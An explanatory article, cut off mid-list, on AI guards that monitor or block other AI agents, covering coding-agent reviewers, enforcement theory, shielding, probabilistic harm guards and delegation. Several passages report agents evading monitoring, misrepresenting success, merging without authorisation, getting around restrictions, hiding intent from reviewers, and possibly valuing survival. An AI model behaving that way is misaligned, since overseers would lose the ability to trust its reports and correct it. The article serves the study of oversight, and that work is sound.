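# AI systems that oversee other AI systems, and how the overseer can be subverted

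## What it means for one AI system to oversee another

AI oversight of AI means using one artificial intelligence system to watch another and to report, block, correct or limit what it does. Its main users are the companies that build large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can write, reason and operate other software. These companies now run their models as agents, which carry out a task over many steps, executing commands and editing files with little human involvement. According to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), AI monitors have become the main oversight of the agents that developers run internally, and developers often build those monitors from their own internal models.

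When one AI system oversees another, there are three parties. The guard, also called the overseer, is the AI system or program that watches or limits another system, called the guarded system. The principal is the person or body on whose behalf the guard acts. The guard has to gather evidence about the guarded system, judge it against some standard, and act on the judgment.

### A coding agent and its reviewer

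*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by the AI company Anthropic, gives a simple example. A user asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a project's code, stored either locally on the user's machine or remotely on a server that colleagues may share. The agent listed the remote branches, picked out a group by pattern and issued a command to delete them. By default, Claude Code used to ask the user's permission before running a command like this. In the newer "auto mode", a second model reviews the command, and Anthropic designed it to stop this one because the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the local branches. Here the user is the principal, the reviewing model is the guard and the coding agent is the guarded system.

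The reviewer sees only the user's messages and the commands that the agent tries to run. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose, so that the agent cannot talk the reviewer into a bad decision, and whatever the agent has read in files and web pages, because an attacker can plant instructions there. When Anthropic put this material back, the reviewer did worse on a set of test cases. When the reviewer saw only the commands, without the user's messages, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Because the reviewer doesn't see what the agent has read, it also can't always check where a detail in a command came from. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent looked the name up or made it up.

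To judge a command, the reviewer checks it against more than twenty default rules, which prohibit actions such as destroying data, switching off logs or sending files to outsiders. It then checks whether any exceptions apply and whether the user authorised the action. Anything the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Commands first get a quick yes-or-no check, and only those flagged get a slower check with written reasoning.

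A blocked command goes back to the agent with a reason and an instruction to look for a safer path. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, the agent stops and a person takes over. OpenAI runs a similar reviewer for its coding agent, Codex, which normally works inside a sandbox, a closed-off area of the computer with limited access to anything else. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative count from use inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. After the seven refusals, the agent found a safer alternative four times and stopped to ask the user three times.

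Larger systems divide the same work among several overseers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, the system pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that nothing is wrong. OpenAI says this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models.

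### False alarms, misses and the chain of thought

A guard can raise a false alarm (a false positive), reporting misconduct where there was none, or it can miss misconduct and pass it as acceptable (a false negative). Anthropic measured both errors for its reviewer. The full two-step check blocked 0.4% of ordinary commands and let through 17% of a small set of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. Using the quick check alone would have cut the misses to 6.6% but raised the false alarms to 8.5%. Hall and Thompson (2026) found the same trade-off in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* when they had AI models search agents' logs for misconduct. The harder they tried to catch every real problem, the more false alarms they had to sift through. The right balance depends on how much harm each error does. In auto mode, a false alarm usually leads to one retry, while a miss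 could lead to the loss of a production database.

How well a guard can do also depends on the evidence available to it. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, uses the word monitorability for how well one can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. An important part of that evidence is the chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts, which can reveal an intention that the action alone would not. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from several AI companies and research groups, recommends monitoring this text alongside other safety methods, but warns that some misconduct will still go unnoticed and that the opportunity may be fragile. Anthropic designed its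 reviewer to ignore the chain of thought. The company treats the two approaches as complementary, because a guard that looks only at actions can catch a harmful command from a model that hides its reasons, while a guard that reads the reasoning can catch a bad intention behind a harmless-looking command.

### How a guard differs from other safeguards

A human supervisor does much the same work as a guard. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene when necessary. Under this definition, technology may support those people but does not replace them. They note that Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires natural persons to oversee high-risk systems. A reviewer like the one in auto mode goes beyond support because it takes over decisions that a person used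 to make.

The case for letting an AI system review another's permission requests rests on how poorly people do it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. The company hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study, and partway through each session replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the AI reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests.

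These differences are large, but they were reported by the company that sells the product, and the testers were not protecting their own code. The study compares the guard with a tired person clicking through prompts. Anthropic had earlier called auto mode "arguably a regression" compared with someone who reads every command carefully. It still advises people to check high-stakes changes themselves, and some customers do. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) quotes an engineer at the software company Gusto who says "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens" and verifies each step by hand when working on live infrastructure.

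A developer can also train a safety rule into the agent itself. OpenAI does this with Codex but still runs a separate reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the main agent is optimised to finish the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as an obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether an action should run, and engineers can test and improve that decision separately. If a trained-in rule fails and there is no separate reviewer, nothing else can stop the agent's action. The separation is incomplete, however. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes the reviewer as another Codex agent with a narrower job, so a weakness in the underlying model could affect both agents.

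An audit before release examines a system under conditions the auditor has arranged, whereas a monitor works while the system is in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for very long tasks that, during limited internal use, got around restrictions in ways existing tests had not captured. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and added a monitor that follows the whole run instead of judging one action at a time. This monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who may find that it was a false alarm. Audits remain useful because they can find a fault before anyone depends on the system. A May 2026 report from the AI Security Institute treats auditing before deployment, monitoring during operation and investigating incidents afterwards as separate parts of oversight. AI systems can help with all three,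 but only monitoring offers a chance to stop an action as it happens.

### The Etzionis' "AI Guardians"

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni proposed this kind of oversight in 2016, in *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values*, and, at greater length, in *Keeping AI Legal*. They wanted to divide AI into operational programs, which do the work, and oversight programs, which keep the operational ones within legal and moral bounds. They called the oversight programs AI Guardians. (OpenAI keeps the policy for its Codex reviewer in a folder named "guardian", whether or not anyone there had the Etzionis in mind.)

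They gave three reasons why people could not oversee AI systems unaided. First, the systems keep learning. A driverless car keeps collecting data after it leaves the factory and may learn to speed from the cars around it, so a certificate issued before its first journey soon becomes unreliable. Second, the systems are opaque. If a bank's program rejects a disproportionate number of Black applicants, a court will want to know whether the programmers intended this or the program came to use race as a proxy on its own, and no expert witness can tell by reading the program. Third, the systems make many choices without human input and may depart from their programmers' guidelines.

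The Etzionis described several kinds of guardian:

| Guardian | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interrogator | Finds out why a system acted as it did, and whether anyone intended it | The cause of a series of drone crashes |
| Auditor | Examines a system's decisions for errors or bias | Treatment advice in intensive care; financial software that steers users to its makers' own products |
| Monitor | Runs alongside the system and keeps it within the law | A driverless car that might learn to speed |
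| Enforcer | Issues warnings and, if they fail, imposes consequences | A military contractor that ignores alerts about repeated hacking |
| Ethics bot | Infers a person's moral preferences and guides that person's devices by them | A program that directs someone's savings to green companies |

*Keeping AI Legal* adds an inspector, which reviews cybersecurity programs and follows up on unauthorised access. The reviewer in the coding example is closest to a monitor, but it also has the power to block, which the Etzionis gave mainly to the enforcer. The AI tools that investigators now use after an incident are a modern counterpart to their interrogator.

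Autonomy matters much more now than it did in 2016. Vorwerck reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under its previous default. He also describes an engineer who started an agent at 10 p.m. and left it running until 5 a.m. with nobody at the keyboard to approve anything.

The original argument from learning fits language models less well, because the model behind a coding agent normally stays the same between sessions until the developer replaces it. But its behaviour can still drift within a long run. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering their instructions as runs grew longer. The company also blames a mismatch between test conditions and real use, which would make a single test insufficient even for a system that never learned.

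Opacity has changed the most. The Etzionis wrote that a program keeps no records of the steps by which it reaches a decision. Agents in 2026 leave an enormous written record. It is an incomplete account of what went on inside the model, and the practical difficulty is reading it all. Hall and Thompson describe how METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the "Hugging Face incident", a hack by a swarm of AI agents. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. A person would need about fifty hours to read a million tokens of English, or roughly 750,000 words, so 1,300 transcripts of that length would take one full-time reader more than thirty years. METR gave most of the reading to AI and spent about $400,000 on it. Routine monitoring has the same problem. SecurityBrief New Zealand, a trade publication, reported that OpenAI had monitored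 tens of millions of internal coding runs in five months, and that about 1,000 conversations triggered alerts serious enough for staff to review.

So the Etzionis were right that people would need AI to oversee AI, although perhaps the best reason now is the volume of work to oversee, which they hardly discussed. They were too optimistic about the AI guardians, which they expected to be cheap and to have "no motives or interests of their own". METR warned that its analysis agents were often unreliable, and that its methods would have failed if those agents had been deceiving it.

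### What a guard constrains, and for whom

A guard can constrain a system's outputs (its answers and actions) or its objectives (what it is trying to bring about). The coding agent's reviewer constrains outputs. It blocks the deletion but leaves the agent's task unchanged, so the agent looks for another way to complete it. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that a model hiding its intent may get past the reviewer by submitting a request that looks harmless, or by acting inside the sandbox, where the reviewer sees nothing. An ethics bot constrains objectives by supplying the values another program uses to make choices. This affects more than single actions, but someone has to decide whose values the bot supplies.

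The Etzionis thought different guardians should serve different parties. Ethics bots were to follow the user, not the owner, the programmer or the government, while other guardians would enforce laws that bind everyone. Real guards can also answer to several parties at once. Anthropic writes the fixed part of the instructions for its auto mode reviewer, and the user specifies which servers and code repositories to trust. Anthropic explains that an employer can also add prohibitions that hold even when its own staff ask for an exception. If an employer has prohibited posting files to an outside service and an engineer explicitly tells the agent to do it, the reviewer should refuse, and the engineer would have to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

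## Guards that check outputs and actions

Firewalls and the parts of an operating system that control access to files constrain outputs, as the reviewer in Claude Code does. Even a guard of this kind that never misjudged a command could not enforce every rule, because it can observe only part of what matters and has only a few ways to respond. Computer scientists worked out many of these limits for ordinary software long before coding agents existed, and the same limits apply to guards for AI agents.

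### What a guard can enforce by stopping a system

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied guards that watch one run of a program, step by step, and can only end it. Such a guard sees what the program has done so far and the step it is about to take. It does not see what the program will do later, or what it would have done with different inputs. Schneider showed that these guards can enforce only "safety properties", rules under which some bad thing never happens. (The term is technical. The bad thing need not be dangerous.)

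The argument follows from the guard's position. It has only one run in front of it, so the rule must sort runs into acceptable and unacceptable ones individually, without comparing them. The guard also cannot count on a later step to repair a bad beginning, because the program might stop before it gets there. And it has to act at some definite moment. If OK(r) means "run r is acceptable", the last two points become:

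- If OK(b) is false for a beginning b, then OK is false for every run that starts with b.
- If OK(r) is false, then OK is already false for the first i steps of r, for some number i.

A rule that a program may not send messages after reading a file passes both tests. The guard only has to record whether the program has read a file. If it has, the guard ends the run at the first attempt to send a message.

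A guard cannot enforce a rule that something good must eventually happen. Suppose a seller has to deliver whatever a customer has paid for. However long the customer has waited, the seller might still deliver at the next step, so the guard can never declare a breach. It can enforce a weaker rule, that the seller does nothing after a payment except deliver, but the seller can obey that by doing nothing at all. Similarly, a reviewer can stop a coding agent from deleting a database but cannot make it finish the job.

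A deadline turns an open-ended promise into a safety property, but this does not always help. If the rule is that nobody waits more than 100 steps for a resource, the guard can enforce it by halting the program in time, though the person waiting still doesn't get the resource. If the limit is 100 seconds, the guard can't enforce it, because time keeps passing after the program halts.

A guard that watches a single run also cannot enforce rules that depend on comparing runs. Schneider's example is a restriction on information flow, which limits what people can infer about one piece of data by observing another. The same problem arises if a rule prohibits the Etzionis' bank program from letting race affect a loan decision. One rejected application cannot show a breach, because the answer depends on what the program would have decided for an otherwise identical applicant of another race. To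 find out, an auditor has to rerun the program with the race changed or compare many decisions.

A guard can sometimes get around this by enforcing a stricter rule that it can check. For example, a ban on all messages after a file is read prevents some leaks but also blocks harmless messages. In the extreme case, a guard can satisfy every safety property by never letting the program start.

Schneider's guards also depend on conditions outside the rule. The guard must see every relevant step and be able to halt the program, and the program must not be able to alter the guard, because it could then subvert it. Seeing every step is difficult because a program may have many ways to send a message, and the guard's definition of "send" has to cover them all. Developers of AI agents also can't take the power to halt a system for granted. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research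 Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists interruptibility among ten principles for managing agents, but still counts the ability to intervene while an agent is running as a research priority.

### Guards that suppress or insert actions

Ending the whole run is a blunt response. In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) asked what a guard could enforce if it could also change the stream of actions. They modelled guards as automata, abstract machines that change state as they read each action.

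| Guard | Powers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation automaton | Ends the run | Stops a program that tries to send a message after reading a file |
| Suppression automaton | Ends the run or drops single actions | Drops an insecure login and waits for a secure one |
| Insertion automaton | Ends the run or adds actions | Shows the driver a ticket for a cable car passenger who boards without showing one |
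| Edit automaton | Does all of these | Holds back a purchase until the buyer pays |

They set two conditions for useful enforcement: the guard's output must obey the rule (soundness), and a run that already obeyed the rule must keep its meaning (transparency). Without transparency the problem is trivial, since a guard could replace every run with some fixed, harmless sequence.

Their main example is a market in which anyone who takes apples must pay for them, either before or after taking them. Suppose a customer takes three apples before paying. A guard that can only end the run must either allow the action, in which case payment may never follow, or stop the run, which may ruin an honest purchase. An edit automaton holds the action back until the payment arrives, then releases both together. If the customer does something else, it issues a warning and cancels the purchase. Databases handle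 transactions in much the same way.

Ligatti and colleagues proved that an edit automaton can enforce any rule that judges finite runs one at a time. It does so by holding back every action until the sequence so far obeys the rule, and then releasing the whole batch. For the seller who has to deliver after payment, this guard would work like an escrow service. It could not force a delivery, but no payment would go through without one.

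The catch is the delay. If each acceptable action has to go through before the next one arrives, edit automata can enforce only safety properties, just like guards that merely stop a program. The reason is that the guard must alter a bad beginning in case it stays bad, and if the run later turns out well, it is too late to undo the alteration. (The result assumes a program that might attempt any actions in any order. If engineers have already edited the program so that it always closes its files before exiting, a guard can safely let it open one.)

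This is a serious restriction for AI agents. A coding agent usually needs the result of one command before it can choose the next, so a guard cannot hold back fifty commands and judge them together. Developers can recover some of the benefit by letting the agent work on a private copy and checking the finished changes before they reach the shared project. That doesn't help with an email or a payment, which takes effect outside the copy. Editing also does not solve the problem of comparing runs, and a guard cannot insert an action that needs a password the guard does not have.

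### Shielding

Stopping a program at the last moment may also be too late. A guard can halt the software that controls a valve, but if the valve is open, the water keeps flowing. In such cases the guard has to plan ahead, which requires some model of the world.

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, built guards of this kind for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. A learner of this sort tries bad actions as well as good ones. Their guard, which they call a shield, keeps it within a rule both during and after training. They construct a shield in five steps:

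1. Engineers write the rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must hold now, next or always.
2. They write a rough model of the environment, covering everything that could happen after each action. The model may include events that never occur, but it must not leave out any that can.
3. A program combines the rule and the model into a game. The controller chooses actions, the environment chooses any outcome the model allows, and the controller loses if the rule is broken.
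4. The program works backwards from the losing positions to find every position from which the controller can avoid losing, whatever the environment does.
5. In operation, the shield permits an action only if every possible outcome leads to one of those winning positions.

One of their examples is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve adds between 1 and 2 litres a second, and users draw off up to 1 litre a second. To limit wear, the valve has to keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The learner has to save energy, and the shield has to keep the tank from overflowing or running dry.

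The shield has to allow for the worst case, in which 2 litres flow in each second and nothing flows out. If the valve must stay open for one more second, the level can be at most 98 litres. With two seconds left it can be at most 96, and with three, at most 94. The shield must therefore block the valve from being opened when the level is above 94 litres.

| Level when the valve opens | After 1 second | After 2 seconds | After 3 seconds |
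|---|---|---|---|
| 94 litres | 96 | 98 | 100 |
| 95 litres | 97 | 99 | 101 (overflow) |
| 98 litres | 100 | 102 (overflow) | 104 (overflow) |

A guard that checked only the next second would let the valve open at 98 litres, because 100 is still within the limit. One second later, it would have no safe action left. The paper's cutoff is 93 litres, because its rule requires the level to stay strictly below 100. The same reasoning applies when the tank is nearly empty. A closed valve must stay closed for three seconds, during which users may draw 3 litres, so the shield keeps water flowing in until the level reaches 4.

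Alshiekh and colleagues also wanted the shield to interfere as little as possible, so it forbids an action only if, according to the model, taking it could make a breach unavoidable. A shield can sit before the learner and give it a list of safe actions, or after the learner and replace unsafe choices. A shield placed after the learner works even with a system that has finished training. But the learner may then never stop proposing unsafe actions, because the shield replaces them with safe ones, and Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield has to stay on after training.

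Shielding did not reduce performance in the tests. In a simulation, a shielded car never crashed and learned faster than an unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training. The tank's game had 602 positions, and the program built the tank's shield in less than a second.

These environments were small, however, and the guarantee depends on the model being accurate. If the inflow could reach 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 94 litres could bring the level to 103, even with the shield working as designed. The paper describes the need for a model as the method's main drawback. A rough model of a water tank is easy to write, but nobody has a complete list of what might happen after a coding agent runs a command on a company's servers.

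### Rejecting actions that are probably harmful

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) consider what a guard should do if it does not know which model of the world is right. They compare the problem to taking advice from a committee in which one unidentified member has the correct theory. The majority may be wrong, so following it is risky. Following whoever predicts the most harm is safe, but that member's theory may be very implausible. The guard they propose uses the most pessimistic theory that is still reasonably plausible.

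Each theory starts with a prior probability, which the guard updates by Bayes' rule as data arrive. The result is the theory's posterior probability. The guard ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps a theory if

P(theory | data) ≥ α × (the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it)

where α is a number between 0 and 1. It then rejects an action if

the largest value of P(harm | action, theory, data) among the kept theories > C

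where C is the highest risk the principal will accept.

Suppose there are three theories, α is 0.1 and C is 15%:

| Theory | Probability given the data | Chance that the action causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 1% |
| B | 25% | 20% |
| C | 5% | 90% |

Theory B stays because its 25% is more than a tenth of 95%, and theory C drops out because its 5% is less than a tenth of 100%. The highest remaining estimate is B's 20%, so the guard rejects the action. A guard that took the weighted average of all three theories would get about 10% and allow it. Lowering α to 0.04 would keep theory C too and raise the estimate to 90%, so a smaller α makes the guard more cautious.

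If α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guard never underestimates the risk of any action at any time. This guarantee holds because data produced by the true theory rarely lower that theory's probability by much. The chance that its probability ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ. If it never falls that far, it stays above α, so the guard keeps the true theory, and the highest estimate among the kept theories can't be lower than the true theory's own.

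The guarantee assumes that the true theory is on the list, with a prior above zero, and that the guard can calculate the probabilities. In realistic settings it can only approximate them. The guard must also be very cautious for the guarantee to hold. The paper's experiment started with 1,024 equally likely theories, so a 95% guarantee would require α to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005.

In that experiment, an agent chose among ten actions with unknown rewards, up to 25 times in a row. The environment "exploded" if a reward exceeded a limit, so pursuing high rewards conflicted with safety. Each setting was run for 10,000 episodes. With a small α, the guard rejected almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, the guard seldom intervened and the agent often died. At values in between, where the agent could still do useful work, the cautious rule showed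 no clear advantage over the simpler guard that averages over the theories, even though the cautious rule is backed by a proof. It performed about as well, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

The experiment also showed that a guard that judges actions one at a time can let risk accumulate. Even with a "cheating" guard that knew the true probabilities, many episodes ended in an explosion when C was 10%. Twenty-five actions that each carry a 10% risk together give a 93% chance of an explosion. The same happens in long agent runs. If each of a thousand actions has an independent 0.01% chance of harm, the chance of at least one harmful action is roughly 10%.

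A more basic objection is that somebody has to specify "harm" before the guard can estimate its probability. Bengio and colleagues treat harm as a yes-or-no variable and point out that developers need not define it exactly. But the guard still needs data that carry information about harm, and they leave the question of how to produce those data to future work. They suggest stating the rule in ordinary language and treating its meaning as one more uncertainty. If deleting a colleague's old branch is harm under one plausible reading of the rule but not under another, the cautious guard would use the stricter reading.

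This approach handles ambiguity well, but if none of the theories counts some loss as harm, the guard will allow that loss however cautious its settings are. As long as the records are accurate, "harm occurred" and "someone recorded harm" fit the data equally well, so more data won't show which of them the guard should predict. A small enough α keeps both theories under consideration. Overcaution is also an open problem, because a simple theory may fit all the data and still predict harm from harmless actions.

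### Scientist AI

The 2024 guard needs a source of honest probabilities. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed one called Scientist AI, which is being developed by LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio helps to lead. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio describes a system with no goals and no memory that estimates how likely a statement is to be true. Used as a guard on an untrusted agent, it would estimate whether a proposed action is likely to cause harm, and if so, the action would be blocked.

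*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to train a predictor to serve as a guard with no stake in what happens next. The training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the predictor learns to explain what people write rather than imitate it. Training also never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers, a condition the paper calls consequence-invariance. The predictor may learn to forecast the consequences of an action, but developers must not select one version over another because its answers led to better outcomes.

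Their guardrail uses a different test from the 2024 one. It compares acting with doing nothing, and withholds the output if

log-odds(harm if the system acts) − log-odds(harm if it abstains) > a set threshold

where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). Suppose an action raises the chance of harm from 1% to 2%. The difference is about 0.7, because the odds have roughly doubled. If the chance of harm is 10% anyway and the action raises it to 10.1%, the difference is only about 0.01. A fixed 5% limit would allow the first action and reject the second, although the second adds much less risk. The comparison with doing nothing therefore suits a guard that works in situations that are already dangerous.

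Most of the paper concerns whether the predictor might itself turn out to be dangerous. Its central theorem is

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with about the same training score, before training favours any of them. C_bad is the most that training can multiply that share. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) argues that both should be small. To cause serious harm, a predictor would have to underestimate the danger in many separate answers that fit together, which is unlikely to happen by chance, and nothing in the training rewards it. The paper supports this claim with argument rather than measurement, and says that experiments to test the assumptions are still to come.

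The theorem also does not cover most of the ways a guard could fail in practice, including mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, misuse by people, hostile inputs, and several predictors working together. The step of the design that turns raw text into labelled claims exists only as a list of requirements. A LawZero research director calls Scientist AI "the ideal solution for monitoring and guard-railing frontier AI systems", which goes well beyond what the paper establishes. The design addresses the important worry that the guard has hidden goals of its own, but it does not show how many harmful actions a real guard would catch.

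*AI Safety* (2026) describes how such a guard might work when an agent proposes to install a software patch. The predictor estimates the likely benefits and harms and how uncertain they are. A separate layer of software permits the installation only if these estimates satisfy limits set in advance. The paper also recommends adding other, partly independent controls, so that the predictor is not the only safeguard.

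### Blocking, advising and refusing

In the patch example, the predictor's output is only advice, and other software acts on it. There are three main options for how much a guard's verdict counts, and this choice is separate from how the guard reaches the verdict.

| Type of guard | If it objects | If it does not object | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides | The action does not run | The action runs | The auto mode reviewer in Claude Code |
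| Only advises | Someone gets a warning, but the action may still run | The action runs, if nothing else stops it | A monitor that alerts staff |
| May refuse but never authorise | The action does not run | The action still needs permission from elsewhere | An employer's ban that its staff cannot override |

An advisory guard enforces nothing by itself. Schneider noted that guards that can only notify a program, not end it, can enforce fewer rules than guards that can do either. But an advisory guard has time to read a whole run, or compare thousands of runs, before it reports, so it can look for the biased lending and missed deliveries that a blocking guard cannot rule out. A false alarm takes somebody's attention but doesn't interrupt the work. However, a warning may arrive after the damage is done.

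A guard that decides whether an action goes ahead can prevent damage, but it also takes over the power to approve actions. The auto mode reviewer replaces the user's approval, so when it misses a harmful action, that action goes ahead without the check the user would otherwise have made.

The refuse-only design avoids this. An action runs only if someone with the authority to permit it has done so and no guard blocks it. Schneider showed that when several guards work in tandem, a run has to satisfy all of their rules. Adding a guard can therefore shrink the set of permitted actions but never enlarge it. Even if a refuse-only guard misses everything, the principal is no worse protected than before.

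That holds only if the other permission is a real check. Anthropic's testers refused few of the dangerous commands they were shown, which suggests that it often is not. People may also read requests less carefully once they know a guard is checking too. The guard's silence would then in effect authorise the action, even if the guard was not designed to do so.

There is also a legal reason to keep permission separate from a guard's check. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that technical controls can show that an agent had access to something, but not under whose legal authority it acted or who is responsible for the result. They propose tying every agent to an identified legal person and checking its actions against legal instruments in real time. If they are right, the fact that a guard did not block an action should not count as authority to take it,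 because a guard cannot be held responsible.

Guards that block actions can leave a system with nothing it is allowed to do. Schneider's guards combine easily because they can always end the run, which never breaks a safety property, but some systems have to keep acting. Suppose the water tank had a second guard that, for hygiene, prevented the valve from staying closed for more than an hour. If nobody drew any water for an hour and the level stood at 96 litres, one guard would block opening the valve and the other would block leaving it closed. Both rules are reasonable and both guards are working correctly, but no permitted action is left. Building a single shield from both rules would have exposed the conflict in advance, since no way of operating the valve can satisfy both if nobody ever draws water.

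Designers therefore have to decide what happens after a refusal. Auto mode has the agent try another approach and eventually brings in a person, while a refusal by Scientist AI can trigger a fallback chosen beforehand. A coding agent can usually wait for an answer with little harm, but stopping a car on a motorway can be dangerous.

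## Guards that shape or limit objectives

A guard can shape or limit an agent's objectives so that the agent never proposes a harmful command, rather than blocking the command once it is proposed. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) similarly distinguishes controlling an AI system's motivations from controlling the options open to it. Carlsmith's standard for motivations is that they should prevent rogue behaviour even where the system could succeed at it.

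A good objective would guide the agent even where no reviewer is watching. But while a reviewer can inspect a command directly, developers have to infer an objective from behaviour, and two systems with different objectives can behave identically for a long time.

### Ethics bots

The Etzionis' ethics bot would guide a person's devices by that person's own values. According to *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values*, it would first learn those values by reading many thousands of items about what the person had done, some public and some from the person's own computers. A driverless car would still have to reach its destination, but the bot would tell it whether to drive as fast as the law allows or save fuel, and whether to wake a sleeping passenger if the car came across an accident.

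The Etzionis had considered simpler methods. Users could enter their own preferences, but few people would work through a long menu of ethical choices for every device they own. Designers could use the community's values instead, but people who agree that the environment matters may still disagree about whether a car should idle at a stop sign. The Etzionis also trusted behaviour more than self-reports, since someone may claim to go to church regularly when their car's parking record shows only a few visits a year.

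Nest's smart thermostat has been described as a simple ethics bot. It observed a household for a week and then set the heating to suit it. When the thermostat instead chose settings up to two degrees away from people's preferences to save energy, many rejected the change. They could feel the difference, but they would have had more trouble noticing if a program that chose their investments had drifted slightly from their values.

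Behaviour is also ambiguous evidence of a person's values. Someone who buys the cheapest food may not care how farms treat their workers, or may just be short of money. A bot that learns from everything a person does will also learn from their lapses. The Etzionis wanted users to be able to override the bot at any time, but also to commit themselves in advance, for example by having it stop them from taking over the car in a fit of road rage. These features conflict when the angry driver reaches for the controls. The bot must either obey the override or enforce the earlier instruction, and it can't tell from past behaviour which should take priority.

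The Cambridge philosophers Price and Vold raise two broader problems for machines that steer people by values. First, people are confused and divided about their ideals, so it is hard to tell a machine precisely enough what to aim for. Second, if the machine succeeds, people may lose some of their autonomy. An AI system that allocated resources in a health service might be fairer than people, but senior doctors would lose some of their discretion. The ethics bot largely avoids the loss of autonomy because it follows the user's values and the user can overrule it. But it also copies the user's faults. If the user ignores the suffering of strangers, the bot will direct the user's devices to do the same.

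### Supervised delegation

Another approach is to narrow the system's objective. In *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates*, Tallinn and Ngo propose "supervised delegation", in which AI systems make decisions for people on request but have no lasting goals outside the tasks they receive. Such a delegate is more flexible than a tool with a fixed set of functions, but unlike a fully autonomous system, it does not pursue its own aims between tasks.

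Under one definition, a delegate is aligned with its principal if it "tries to do only what that human intends it to do", within the scope of the tasks the person has delegated. The delegate has to work out that scope from the wording and context of the request, as a human assistant would. If a user asks it to "clean up old branches", it should consider whether the user meant to include branches that colleagues share. The definition concerns what the delegate is trying to do, so an honest misunderstanding or a failed attempt doesn't make it misaligned.

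Tallinn and Ngo add a principle of deference, under which developers should be wary of systems that act against their principal's explicit instructions. A system that tried to serve someone's deeper interests might conclude that it understood them better than the person did, and then hide information or disobey. Deference applies only to instructions not to act, so a delegate may still refuse to do something illegal or unethical.

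This limits how helpful a delegate can be. If it were asked to rename some files and found that the backups had stopped working, it would not repair them without permission. It also would not stop its user from making a series of bad choices. Tallinn and Ngo accept these drawbacks because a clear boundary is easier to train and makes a gradual slide into full autonomy less likely.

The guard's job is to keep the delegate within that boundary. Users would report when the system misunderstood them or acted without instructions, and developers would use those reports to train later versions. Training could penalise even helpful behaviour if it went beyond the task. Judging whether an action was part of the task is much easier than judging all its long-term consequences, so a guard can do this more easily than it can decide what is good for the user.

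Present-day coding agents work much like delegates and mostly, but not always, stay within their tasks. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe evasion of monitoring in about 2% and severe misrepresentation of success in about 2%. Some agents merged changes into the main version of a project without authorisation.

Even a correct system of rewards and penalties may not produce a delegate with the right objective. Tallinn and Ngo imagine training an AI system to follow instructions in a virtual world full of traps that would disable it. The system earns a reward for each completed instruction, so it learns to avoid the traps. It may avoid them only to finish its tasks, or it may have come to treat survival as a goal in itself. Both versions earn nearly the same reward, so training does little to favour one over the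 other.

Developers could separate the two by sometimes instructing the system to walk into a trap and rewarding it for obeying. That works for a conflict they have thought of. But a system trained on a wide range of real tasks will encounter many other things that usually accompany success, such as more computing power or access to more files, and developers would have to find and break each of those links too.

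### One model's judgments as another's reward

Training by trial and error can take billions of steps, far more than people can rate. Developers therefore often have one model judge the work of another and use its judgments as the reward. The process works like this:

1. The developer's staff describe what they want, either in written rules or by rating examples.
2. The model in training attempts a task several times. The attempts differ because chance plays a part in each.
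3. A judge model reads the attempts and either scores them or picks the better of two.
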